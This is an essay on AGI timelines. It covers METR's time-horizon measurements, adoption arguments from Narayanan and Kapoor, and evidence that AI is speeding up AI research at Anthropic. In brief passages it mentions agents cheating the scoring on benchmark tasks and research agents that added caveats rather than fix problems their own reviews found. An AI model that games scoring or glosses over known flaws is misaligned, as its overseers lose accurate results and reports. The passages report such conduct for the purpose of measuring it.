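Narayanan's research group has measured reliability, which is close to what Marcus is worried about. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan explains that an AI agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on 70% of tasks, or fail unpredictably 30% of the time on any task. A company could safely give the first agent the tasks it always gets right, but could never leave the second unsupervised. Most benchmarks give both agents the same score. His group combined 10 to 12 measures of reliability, including whether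 an agent handles small changes and detects its own failures. Over about two years of new models, accuracy rose dramatically but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

This supports Marcus on reliability but not on progress in general. In 2022 he wrote that deep learning was hitting a wall, and AI has since written large programs and proved famous open conjectures in mathematics. At the end of 2024 he made a more precise prediction, in a bet with the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage. Marcus wins if AI can do fewer than eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. One task, turning written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, looks close to done. Three others are writing Pulitzer-quality books, writing Oscar-quality screenplays and making Nobel-quality scientific discoveries. Brundage needs eight tasks, so he can win only if AI does at least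 one of those three.

If Marcus lost the bet, which would happen within 13 months, his view would be seriously weakened. A win would be weaker evidence in his favor, because an AI could fail to write a great novel and still do most office work. A better test of his argument about reliability is whether companies let agents handle payments, contracts or medical records unchecked, and whether those agents then make fewer serious mistakes than staff did.

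### One sceptic's 0.1%

In October 2025 a sceptic in an online forum put the chance of AGI by 2032 at well under 0.1%. The sceptic defined AGI strictly, as a system that learns from as few examples as a person does and matches people in reliability, adaptability and originality. The sceptic argued that benchmarks mostly contain tasks that software can grade, that LLMs had achieved little in real workplaces, and that training data would soon run short. The sceptic concluded that AGI would need a new approach and thought seven years was too short to turn a new idea into a working system.

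The best reply came from a critic who agreed that LLMs wouldn't lead to AGI. The critic pointed out that LLMs were little more than a paper or two in 2018, and seven years later they were solving problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. A successor to LLMs would start with far more computing power and better software. The crucial idea might also have been published years ago, in a paper that hardly anybody has read. The critic would have accepted an estimate of "under 20%".

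The sceptic answered with slower examples. One was backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, which was invented four decades before neural networks made their breakthrough in image recognition. Examples on both sides justify uncertainty, but not odds of a thousand to one. Another critic objected to the definition because AI is so fast and cheap that it might automate a job without learning as efficiently as a person.

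The figure also allows almost no chance of being wrong about LLMs. Three-quarters of the researchers in the AAAI survey doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Someone who agrees with them might still give LLMs a 5% chance of being enough for AGI, and a 10% chance of producing it by 2032 if they are. Those estimates imply a 0.5% chance of AGI by 2032 from LLMs alone, at least five times the sceptic's figure.

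Several of the sceptic's examples look weaker after 14 months. At the time, the best AI systems scored under 30% on ARC-AGI-2, and the sceptic suggested using its puzzles to identify an AI in a Turing test. The sceptic also said that LLMs had not produced a single useful new idea in any field, and did not expect agents to improve rapidly. The claim about learning from few examples has held up better outside games. If, well before 2032, an AI could join a company and learn an unfamiliar job from the same few weeks of instruction as a new employee, that would be strong evidence against the claim.

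### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and their argument doesn't depend on LLMs having a fatal flaw. *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, calls AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. Their model has four stages: inventing AI methods, building applications, early adoption, and adaptation, in which organisations rebuild themselves around the technology.

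| Stage | Example in software | Why it takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | A better language model | AI has to learn some skills by practising them in the real world |
| Application | A coding agent | Someone has to turn the model into a dependable product |
| Early adoption | Programmers learn to supervise agents | Users have to discover what AI gets wrong |
| Adaptation | Companies write their own software instead of buying it | Firms have to change jobs, training and management |

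Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, gives an example from law. A new LLM is an invention, a legal research tool based on it is an application, and persuading large numbers of law firms to use the tool is adoption.

Slow adoption can hold back invention too. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss self-driving cars and agents that book travel, which have to fail in the real world before they can learn from those failures. Collecting that experience takes time, and customers may not want products tested on them.

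The historical evidence comes largely from electricity. Factory owners first replaced steam engines with electric ones and left everything else as it was, which didn't work well. The large gains came when they reorganized factories around the assembly line and changed how they trained and hired workers, which took 40 years. Narayanan expects AI agents sold as drop-in replacements for employees to disappoint in the same way.

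He finds a similar pattern in software. Writing and debugging code made up only about a third of a software engineer's work, and the rest was deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. If AI did that third instantly and nothing else changed, engineers would become only 1.5 times as productive. Translation is a more extreme case, because the number of human translators has stayed fairly stable even though AI translation was almost as good as human translation nearly a decade ago.

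Many people can adopt a technology and still use it little. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan noted that 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. He put the gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI saved about a quarter of the hours in which people used it. The usage figures are from 2024, though, and coding agents have become much more capable since.

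The comparison with electricity is weakest for the most capable AI. An AI that matched top experts at all white-collar work could plan a company's reorganisation and help carry it out, which an electric motor couldn't do for a factory. New companies could also use AI from the start, without reorganising anything. Narayanan and Kapoor still have good reason to expect delays from regulation, from knowledge that nobody has written down, and from medical trials that often take 10 to 15 years. But past technologies are a poor guide to how long the rest of adoption would take.

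### Why Narayanan distrusts a single date

In his keynote, Narayanan separates four things that people combine when they talk about AGI: AI that improves itself, AI that thinks like a person, AI that can transform the economy, and superintelligence. Achieving one wouldn't mean achieving the others. He compares them to the islands of Hawaii. Explorers far out at sea can use one name for the group, but as they get closer they need to know which island they are heading for.

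He even agrees, in one sense, that AGI is already here, because current models could be enough to transform the economy over a couple of decades if people built the right products and changed their institutions. On this view, AGI has no single arrival date, just as electricity did not become important in any one year.

That is a good reason not to plan a career around the date of a laboratory announcement. But forecasts of SAR, TED-AI and LEAP's AGI are about what AI will be able to do, so slow adoption can't show that their dates are too early.

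### AI companies as their own first customers

The strongest reply to the argument from slow adoption is that AI research needs very few adopters. An AI company can give a new model to its own engineers on the day it is ready, without finding customers or waiting for a regulator. If the model helps them build a better one, progress can speed up even if most offices have not adopted it. METR's November report suggests this has begun. Daily Maverick's *AI is advancing faster than our plans to manage its consequences* (2026), an opinion article, calls the report a serious empirical basis for thinking that AI may be speeding up AI research, but stresses that the report covers one company and a particular set of tasks.

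Narayanan and Kapoor have become more open to the possibility of self-improving AI over time. Their 2025 essay rejected "fast takeoff" scenarios. In his 2026 keynote, Narayanan said that their framework holds unless something like self-improving AI breaks the pattern, and that companies could achieve self-improvement in the laboratory. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They name progress towards self-improving AI as the first question for their new research organisation, STABL.

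They give two answers to the reply. One is that AI has improved fast at tasks with checkable results, while its performance on open-ended work lags further and further behind. Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, using two unpublished AI papers. They gave AI agents each paper's main research question, thousands of dollars to spend and six days. The researchers who had written the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

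The agents' records show poor judgement more than a lack of ideas. They proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them after tests on low-quality or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day. When their own automated reviews found real problems, they added caveats instead of changing course. Both finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

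Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The research team discloses its own leanings in this debate and recruited collaborators who disagree. Better software around the models might fix some of these failures, such as the unspent budgets, without any improvement in the models. The test also predates GPT-6 Astra.

The other answer is that AI companies have bottlenecks of their own, including computing power, data from real-world experiments, and obstacles nobody has noticed because they aren't yet slowing anything down. If AI made half of a company's research work a hundred times as fast and left the other half unchanged, research overall would go just under twice as fast. METR's doubling is therefore compatible with persistent bottlenecks. A fourfold speed-up would be harder to reconcile with them, because the unchanged part could be no more than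 about a quarter of the original work.

Critics of both answers can look for evidence against them by the end of 2028. If the original authors started accepting most of the agents' papers, and progress at AI companies kept accelerating, Narayanan and Kapoor would have been wrong about AI research. If large employers handed most of their office work to AI within a year or two of AI becoming able to do it, and productivity growth jumped across the economy, they would have been wrong about adoption as well. Neither another benchmark record nor an announcement that AGI had arrived would count against them.

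### Bottlenecks that people can change

Kapoor and colleagues use a chart to compare how seriously people take AI's potential with how seriously they take the bottlenecks. They place many AI company leaders in the corner for taking only the potential seriously, and people who want to protect existing institutions in the corner for taking only the bottlenecks seriously. They put themselves in the corner for taking both seriously. If clinical trials delay new drugs, for example, they want to ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing.

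This means the pace of AI's effects depends partly on choice, which makes it harder to forecast. A country that reformed its drug testing or its rules for legal services might see large effects years before neighbours that had the same models.

Slow adoption also gives little protection against attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* in May 2026 that their argument about jobs does not extend to misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. They hope for stronger defences across society. Daily Maverick reports that the Swiss cyber security centre has since confirmed break-ins made with the help of AI agents, including at operators of critical infrastructure. People defending those systems need to know when attackers will get a new capability, even if most employers take another 20 years to use it well.

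## What measured progress on tasks says about real work

Much of the argument about when AGI will arrive rests on one chart by METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley. It plots the length of tasks that AI can complete, which has risen steeply for years. Forecasters who expect AGI soon often start from this trend. Sceptics reply that the tasks are unlike most people's jobs.

### How METR measures a time horizon

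A time horizon measures how long a task takes a skilled person, not how long the AI runs. Agents usually finish several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure.

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a computer can score the result. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. For most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful times, and for the rest it uses estimates.

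It then gives an AI agent six attempts at each task, and its staff look for runs in which the agent cheated the scoring. Finally, METR fits an S-shaped curve that gives the agent's chance of success at any task length. If a person needs time t, and H is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, the curve is:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ H)^b)

The number b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. H is the 50% horizon, and the 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the curve crosses 80%.

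In May, METR estimated that the Mythos preview had a 50% success rate on tasks of 16 hours or more. Its estimate for 80% success was 3 hours 6 minutes, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*. If the first figure is exactly 16 hours, these two points determine the whole curve relating success rate to task length, which implies 90% success on tasks of about 71 minutes, 95% on tasks of 29 minutes and 99% on tasks of four minutes.

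Marcus objected that nobody has data for success rates of 95% or 99%, and these figures don't provide any. METR says it would need many more short tasks to measure rates that high. But its curve implies that an employer who wants near-perfect reliability can expect it from Mythos only on tasks that take a person minutes rather than days.

A 50% horizon also doesn't show which tasks the agent fails. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Its results therefore resembled a mix of Narayanan's two agents, one that fails predictably and one that fails at random.

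### The trend

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's approximate 50% horizons for some well-known models:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

METR found in its original paper, from March 2025, that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the trend. The doubling time over the whole period was still 196 days. For models released since 2023 it was 131 days, a little over four months, and for models released since 2024 it was 89 days, about three months.

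Some of the faster growth came from changing the tasks. With the old set, the doubling time since 2023 had been 165 days. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper even though the models were the same.

### From three hours to a working month

Extrapolating the trend takes one formula:

doublings needed = log₂(target length ÷ current length)

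From Mythos's 3.1 hours at 80% success to a working month of 167 hours is log₂(53.9), or about 5.75 doublings. That takes 23 months if the horizon doubles every four months and 40 months if it doubles every seven. A working year of 2,000 hours needs about 9.3 doublings. Counting from May 2026, the dates are:

| Target, at 80% success | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
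| Working month (167 hours) | October 2027 | April 2028 | September 2029 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | September 2028 | June 2029 | October 2031 |

The forecast date depends about as much on the choice of target as on the trend. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, requiring year-long tasks instead of month-long ones delays the date by 14 months. Keeping the month-long target but assuming a seven-month doubling time delays it by 17 months. Accepting 50% success instead of 80% makes each date under the four-month trend nine or ten months earlier.

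Nobody knows which target corresponds to AGI, or even to automated coding, as Kokotajlo's switch from three years to one in April showed.

The doubling time could also shorten if agents' ability to repair their own mistakes makes each doubling easier than the last. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon then reaches a working year after 25 months instead of 37, and becomes infinite after 40.

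A slowdown is possible too. *METR Time Horizons* attributed much of the recent speed to companies' rapidly increasing spending on reinforcement learning. It forecast a return to the old seven-month pace in 2026 or 2027, once that training took up a large share of computing budgets.

### Near the top of the scale

METR's measurements are least certain for the longest tasks, where forecasters need them most. Its January task set had only 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. The longest task takes about 30 hours, according to Todd. When a model solves most of the hardest tasks, METR has too few failures to tell where the model's limit is.

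Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, a difference that would take 15 months of progress to cover at a four-month doubling time. Estimates for recent models are also more sensitive to how the data are analysed. In March METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones.

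METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. It gave no robust figure for OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

The 80% horizon is safer to extrapolate from, because it still falls among tasks that METR can measure fairly well. Readers of *METR Time Horizons* noticed that Opus 4.6 was far above the trend at 50% success but almost exactly on it at 80%, so some of the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was probably noise.

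On 20 November METR published new results that include much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some continue to improve exponentially.

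### Why a task is not a job

METR itself lists reasons why an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do a day's work. The people it times are new to each task, and someone who knew the project would often be much faster. Naam reports estimates that they could be up to ten times faster. At that extreme, the person who normally does a 16-hour task in METR's set would finish it in about an hour and a half.

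The tasks also come from only a few fields. When METR looked at other kinds of work, it found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

Real work is messier as well. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes differences that METR acknowledged in its original paper. None of METR's tasks involves other autonomous agents, few require careful use of a scarce resource, and few have severe consequences for a mistake. Success on clean tasks is much weaker evidence about messy ones, and METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks. But Witkin goes too far in concluding that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, since an AI that couldn't do clean tasks would be unlikely to manage messy ones.

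Work that passes a test may still not be good enough to use. In March 2026, METR researchers asked maintainers of software projects to review code changes by AI agents that had passed all the automated tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half, according to METR's *Notes*. Tests check whether a program does what the task specifies, but maintainers also care whether colleagues can understand and change the code later.

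### Work that AI can check for itself

On some software, though, METR's figures greatly understate what AI can do. Greenblatt's 20-fold estimate for Redwood Research covered tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. He put AI's 50% horizon on them at a month to several years, and expected it to reach years or decades by the end of 2026. He thought the 90% horizon would still be only hours or days.

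Greenblatt used agents on two projects that would each take people three to 30 years of work. The agents completed what looked like three to 12 months' worth of useful work. Their code was poor, and they tended to stop before attempting the harder improvements. He had to remind them of their priorities, but their bad choices did little lasting damage because they could keep testing and trying again.

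When tasks are easy to check, a company can train a model on thousands of them, and the model can test its own work while doing a new one. Greenblatt suspects that the model's ability to test its own work matters more. He thinks AI is much worse at tasks that only the company can check, during training, than at tasks the AI can check itself. He thinks the further drop in ability on tasks that are hard for anyone to check is far smaller.

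He also estimated that horizons on ordinary tasks inside AI companies were two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. Together, the two estimates imply that AI's horizon on the most favourable software work was 40 to 60 times its horizon on the average internal task. AI could therefore build a huge program in a demonstration and still fail to finish an afternoon's work on an ordinary task.

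### Real tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI published success rates for its agents on real research tasks. If a typical task lies near the middle of its range of lengths, these rates are enough to draw a rough curve like METR's for March and another for October.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
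| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

At 50% success, the time horizon on real tasks doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's benchmark, but at 80% success it barely changed. The 16-minute horizon in October matches Naam's figure for OpenAI, which allows for ambiguous instructions and broken tools. His figure for Google is nine minutes. He estimates that the horizons predicted from the companies' benchmark scores are 33 times longer than the real one at OpenAI and 41 times longer at Google.

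Naam argues that this gap is growing rapidly. The evidence for the gap's size is more convincing than the evidence for its growth, because few of OpenAI's longer tasks have success rates near 80%. If October's success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the curve would have been steeper, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes instead of 16, and the implied doubling time would have been under eight months. Researchers may also give agents harder work as they come to trust them, which would hide some of the improvement.

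The 50% figures depend less on the shape of the curve. If the five-month doubling continued, OpenAI's agents would complete month-long research tasks half the time by about May 2029. On METR's tasks, if the task length AI can complete half the time doubled every four months from Mythos's 16 hours, it would reach a month in summer 2027.

The agents were sometimes better at other work than at coding. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 35% of the time at launching them. TechRadar reports that between August and October they completed 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analytical tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure. These percentages aren't adjusted for task length, and a message to colleagues is usually quicker to write than a new piece of infrastructure. Still, the results vary too much to say simply that AI is good at software.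 Software engineers also deal with old systems, unclear requirements and failures that appear only at full scale.

### What happened when METR timed developers

Experiments with people avoid the problem of choosing realistic tasks, because the participants bring their own. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers, comparing tasks where they could use AI with tasks where they could not. AI made them 19% slower, but they believed it had made them roughly 20% faster, an overestimate of about 40 percentage points. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* discusses the slowdown alongside the rapid growth in time horizons.

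The trial is good evidence that people can misjudge how much AI helps them. It is much weaker evidence about AI in late 2026, because the models were from early 2025 and the developers were experts working on code they knew well.

METR could not simply repeat its earlier study with newer models. In a February progress report, METR (2026) explained that developers had started to withhold tasks from the follow-up study because they expected AI to speed those tasks up. The remaining tasks were therefore likely to be those on which AI helped least.

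Many developers had also begun to run several agents at once, which makes the time taken for each task misleading. Suppose a developer needs an hour to do a task alone, but can supervise three agents at once, each finishing a similar task in 90 minutes. Each task would take 50% longer, although the developer would finish twice as many tasks per hour. METR is changing the design of its trials and looking at other evidence, such as records of what coding agents do.

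Surveys are easier to run, but their results are less trustworthy. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders, how much AI helped them. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded.

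Gains in speed can exceed gains in value because AI makes some unimportant work very quick. A researcher might use AI to build an elegant dashboard in an hour and count a week saved, although nobody would have spent a week building it without AI. Even the value figures may be too high. Seven people gave at least two answers of tenfold or more. METR could examine public results from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

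If these workers misjudged their time by the same 40 percentage points as the developers in 2025, a reported threefold speed-up would really be about 1.4-fold. The error need not have stayed the same size, and the people who agreed to answer were not a random sample. But the calculation shows that a large self-reported gain is weak evidence of a large real one.

### Fast-growing revenue and slow-growing output

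Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. A company that pays more for AI each month presumably finds it useful. In the first three months of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew at a rate that would multiply it by 81 over a year. Todd thought this rate was probably a record for a company of its size and could not last.

OpenAI's researchers have also become heavy users of coding agents. By October the median researcher was using $2,400 worth a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year. This costs OpenAI less than it would cost a customer, but it takes up computing power that the company could use for other things.

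The measured effect on output and employment has been much smaller, as Narayanan's figures on productivity and translators showed. That is compatible with fast revenue growth, because sales that grow tenfold, from $10 billion to $100 billion, still equal only about a third of one per cent of a $30 trillion economy. Firms also spend on AI before they see results, while they work out what to do with it. Revenue is therefore better evidence that AI is useful for some tasks than that it can take over whole jobs, and economic statistics will be slow to show when it can.

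### A broader index of progress

Like the METR trend, the trend in the ECI, Epoch's index of 37 benchmarks, became about twice as fast in early 2024. This is evidence against the idea that the METR trend is steep simply because AI companies concentrate on the coding tasks METR uses.

According to Naam, about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon among the models METR has tested. At Epoch's recent pace of 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months. This is close to METR's own trend since 2023, though some agreement is expected because the five-point figure comes from the same models.

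The index is less helpful in judging whether progress has accelerated again, because the result can depend on the mix of tests. Todd reported in spring that Mythos was roughly on trend on outside estimates of its ECI score. On Anthropic's own version of the index, the model represented about six months of progress in two months. His best guess was that Anthropic's version has more coding and long agentic tasks, while mathematics has more influence on Epoch's at the high end.

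Both versions also share the main weakness of METR's original tasks, a shortage of open-ended work. Adding more benchmarks broadens the range of subjects but does little to fix this, because benchmarks need answers that someone can mark.

### Mathematics and new ideas

Greenblatt's estimate covered tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Mathematics shows what AI can do when a result is easy to check but requires new ideas.

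In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. In September OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. It shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November a proof found with AI's help settled the Riemann hypothesis, a question about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

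The claim that AI can only recombine familiar solutions is now very hard to defend. The unit distance result is the clearest of the three counterexamples. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up its Navier–Stokes method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The proof is correct either way, but if Buckmaster is right, the AI deserves less credit for the central idea.

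These successes still depend on checking the answers. Suppose an agent has a one in 1,000 chance of proving a theorem, and a company makes 10,000 independent attempts. The company can expect about ten correct proofs, and a computer can pick them out. If the company asked the same agent for 10,000 business strategies, it would have no such way to find the good ones, because trying even a few would take years and a lot of money.

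The mathematics therefore weakens the objection that AI can't come up with important new ideas, because AI evidently can. It does much less to weaken another objection to early AGI, which is that AI may still be poor at recognising which ideas deserve a year of somebody's time when nobody can prove the answer.

### How wide the gap is, and whether it is closing

METR tested that kind of judgment directly in its November tasks. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

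For work that is merely messy, the gap is large but measurable. Naam's ratios of 33 and 41 mean that AI's performance on real tasks at the two companies is a little over five doublings behind its performance on the benchmarks. At a four-month doubling time, that is a lag of about 20 or 21 months. If performance on real work improves as fast as performance on the benchmarks, the lag will stay the same, and AI will reach any given level less than two years later than the benchmarks suggest.

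The evidence so far doesn't show the gap closing. Agents at OpenAI doubled their success on two-to-four-hour tasks in seven months, so AI is getting better at real work. But their implied 50% horizon grew slightly more slowly than METR's trend, and the 80% horizon may have grown much more slowly. The slow improvement in taste that Greenblatt describes also suggests that AI is improving more slowly at real work than on benchmarks. If those differences persist, the gap will widen, and dates predicted from benchmark trends will be increasingly too early.

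Nobody can yet calculate a lag for the most open-ended work. METR can estimate how fast a success rate is rising only once some attempts succeed, and the models' success rate at designing useful evaluations is still zero.

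## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Of the work AI might do, AI research matters most for when AGI arrives, because faster research would bring every later milestone closer. Until this autumn, outsiders could judge the effect only from what AI companies chose to publish. The best independent evidence is now METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which prompted many forecasters to bring their dates forward in November. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. But the assessment covers only one company, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

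### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team amounted to about two and a half full-time people and held about 15 interviews with employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

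METR's summary of what it saw, quoted on thezvi, includes:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models
- figures on training compute and the efficiency of algorithms
- headcounts, staff surveys and counts of code changes
- internal documents about research that AI had done by itself

Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves. Anthropic also refused a few of METR's requests for data.

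The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026) reports in *前OpenAI研究员改口* that Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have gained about 29 a year since. METR estimates that the newer rate is 1.9 times the older one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

That estimate depends partly on three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times when it released Haiku 5.5, and adding the newer models raised the figure to 1.9. Someone who saw only the public models could still argue that Mythos was a one-time jump and that the trend was otherwise unchanged.

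METR also drew on the evidence that Anthropic removed to reach its overall judgement. Most of the staff on the project think Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

### How firm the doubling is

The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 makes the index look more precise than it is. According to Brinsa, it accounts for uncertainty in each model's score but not for the choice of which models to include. When METR tried different assumptions about the relative difficulty of the benchmark tasks, the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

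Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the acceleration fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later rise, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. OpenAI's researchers also use coding agents heavily, but on OpenAI's own index, frontier models have improved only 17% faster than Epoch's long-run trend. That makes it risky to assume that the pace of progress has doubled across the industry.

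The philosopher Toby Ord also estimated that the underlying pace is 1.4 times the old one, but he used a different method, according to 80,000 Hours. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. If the 1.4 figure is right, about 21 of the 29 points gained in a year came from the trend and the other eight from a jump that may not happen again.

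The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the test scores were only the part of METR's reasoning that Anthropic didn't redact, not the main reason for its conclusion. METR also thought a lasting change was more plausible than a single jump because of the newer internal models. The economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to check the comparison with other companies. He had expected to cast doubt on the result, but it convinced him.

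The index can also rise faster without AI doing any of the research. Epoch AI found that progress since 2023 had accelerated on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as other models. METR's baseline already includes about a year of reasoning models, so their arrival is a poor explanation for a change in October 2025. But another new training method could have had a similar effect.

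But METR also cautioned that a few of the growth rates it examined had risen further in recent months, and that the index has sometimes understated how much more useful models had become. For example, scores on mathematical benchmarks have not accelerated much, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

Readers can't assess most of this evidence themselves. METR wrote a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the published version. METR could disclose that a finding depended on redacted information, but not what that information was. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He also promised a report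 with Anthropic's own analysis, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full METR report.

METR's judgement is worth taking seriously because the organisation chose its own methods, reached its own conclusions and disclosed disagreements within its team. The published evidence makes some acceleration at Anthropic likely, but it gives little basis for choosing between 1.4 times and 2 times.

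### How much of it is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but it is much less sure how much AI contributed. The figure of "perhaps 80%" is a guess about October 2026, and METR thinks other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration came from AI.

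The pace picked up at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours, which is consistent with AI being the cause. According to Anthropic's own figures, cited by 80,000 Hours, the share of the company's research work that Claude did from start to finish rose from almost none early this year to about a quarter by August, though people still supervised it.

Researchers also said they used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. With AI writing the code, they could try many more, and one researcher said this had led to "very promising directions". This is a plausible mechanism, but hiring or better data could still be a cause, and Anthropic redacted most of METR's reasons for choosing 80%.

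### From faster researchers to faster progress

AI speeds up research progress by less than it raises researchers' productivity if research also depends on things that AI doesn't speed up.

Suppose a researcher spends half of a 40-hour week on coding, and AI reduces the coding time to zero. The researcher can now do a week's research in 20 hours, so the uplift is 2. But the company still has the same number of chips for running experiments. If labour and computing power for experiments are equally important, doubling the labour speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of √2, or about 1.4.

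Better algorithms are also only one source of progress, because companies keep training models with more computing power. If algorithms and training compute each provided half of the old pace, the new pace is:

(1.4 + 1) ÷ 2 = 1.2

Free coding would therefore double the researchers' output but speed up AI progress by only a fifth.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) follows the same reasoning in reverse. For overall progress to double with no faster growth in training compute, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She widens this to 2 to 3 times because both the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain. Squaring those figures gives a labour uplift of between 4 and 9. She then raises her estimate to about 10, because researchers who work faster also use up the easy discoveries faster.

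An uplift of 10 in this sense would speed up research more than having ten times as many researchers, because they would get in each other's way. Cotra compares it to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes in the rest of the world.

Her estimate is close to the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported, but that figure adds little support. It came from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated it as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on an earlier staff survey, citing its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

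Controlled trials can err in the other direction. METR's (2026) follow-up trial with software developers probably missed the most active AI users and the tasks that developers withheld. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which could have affected who took part.

### What eight times as much code implies

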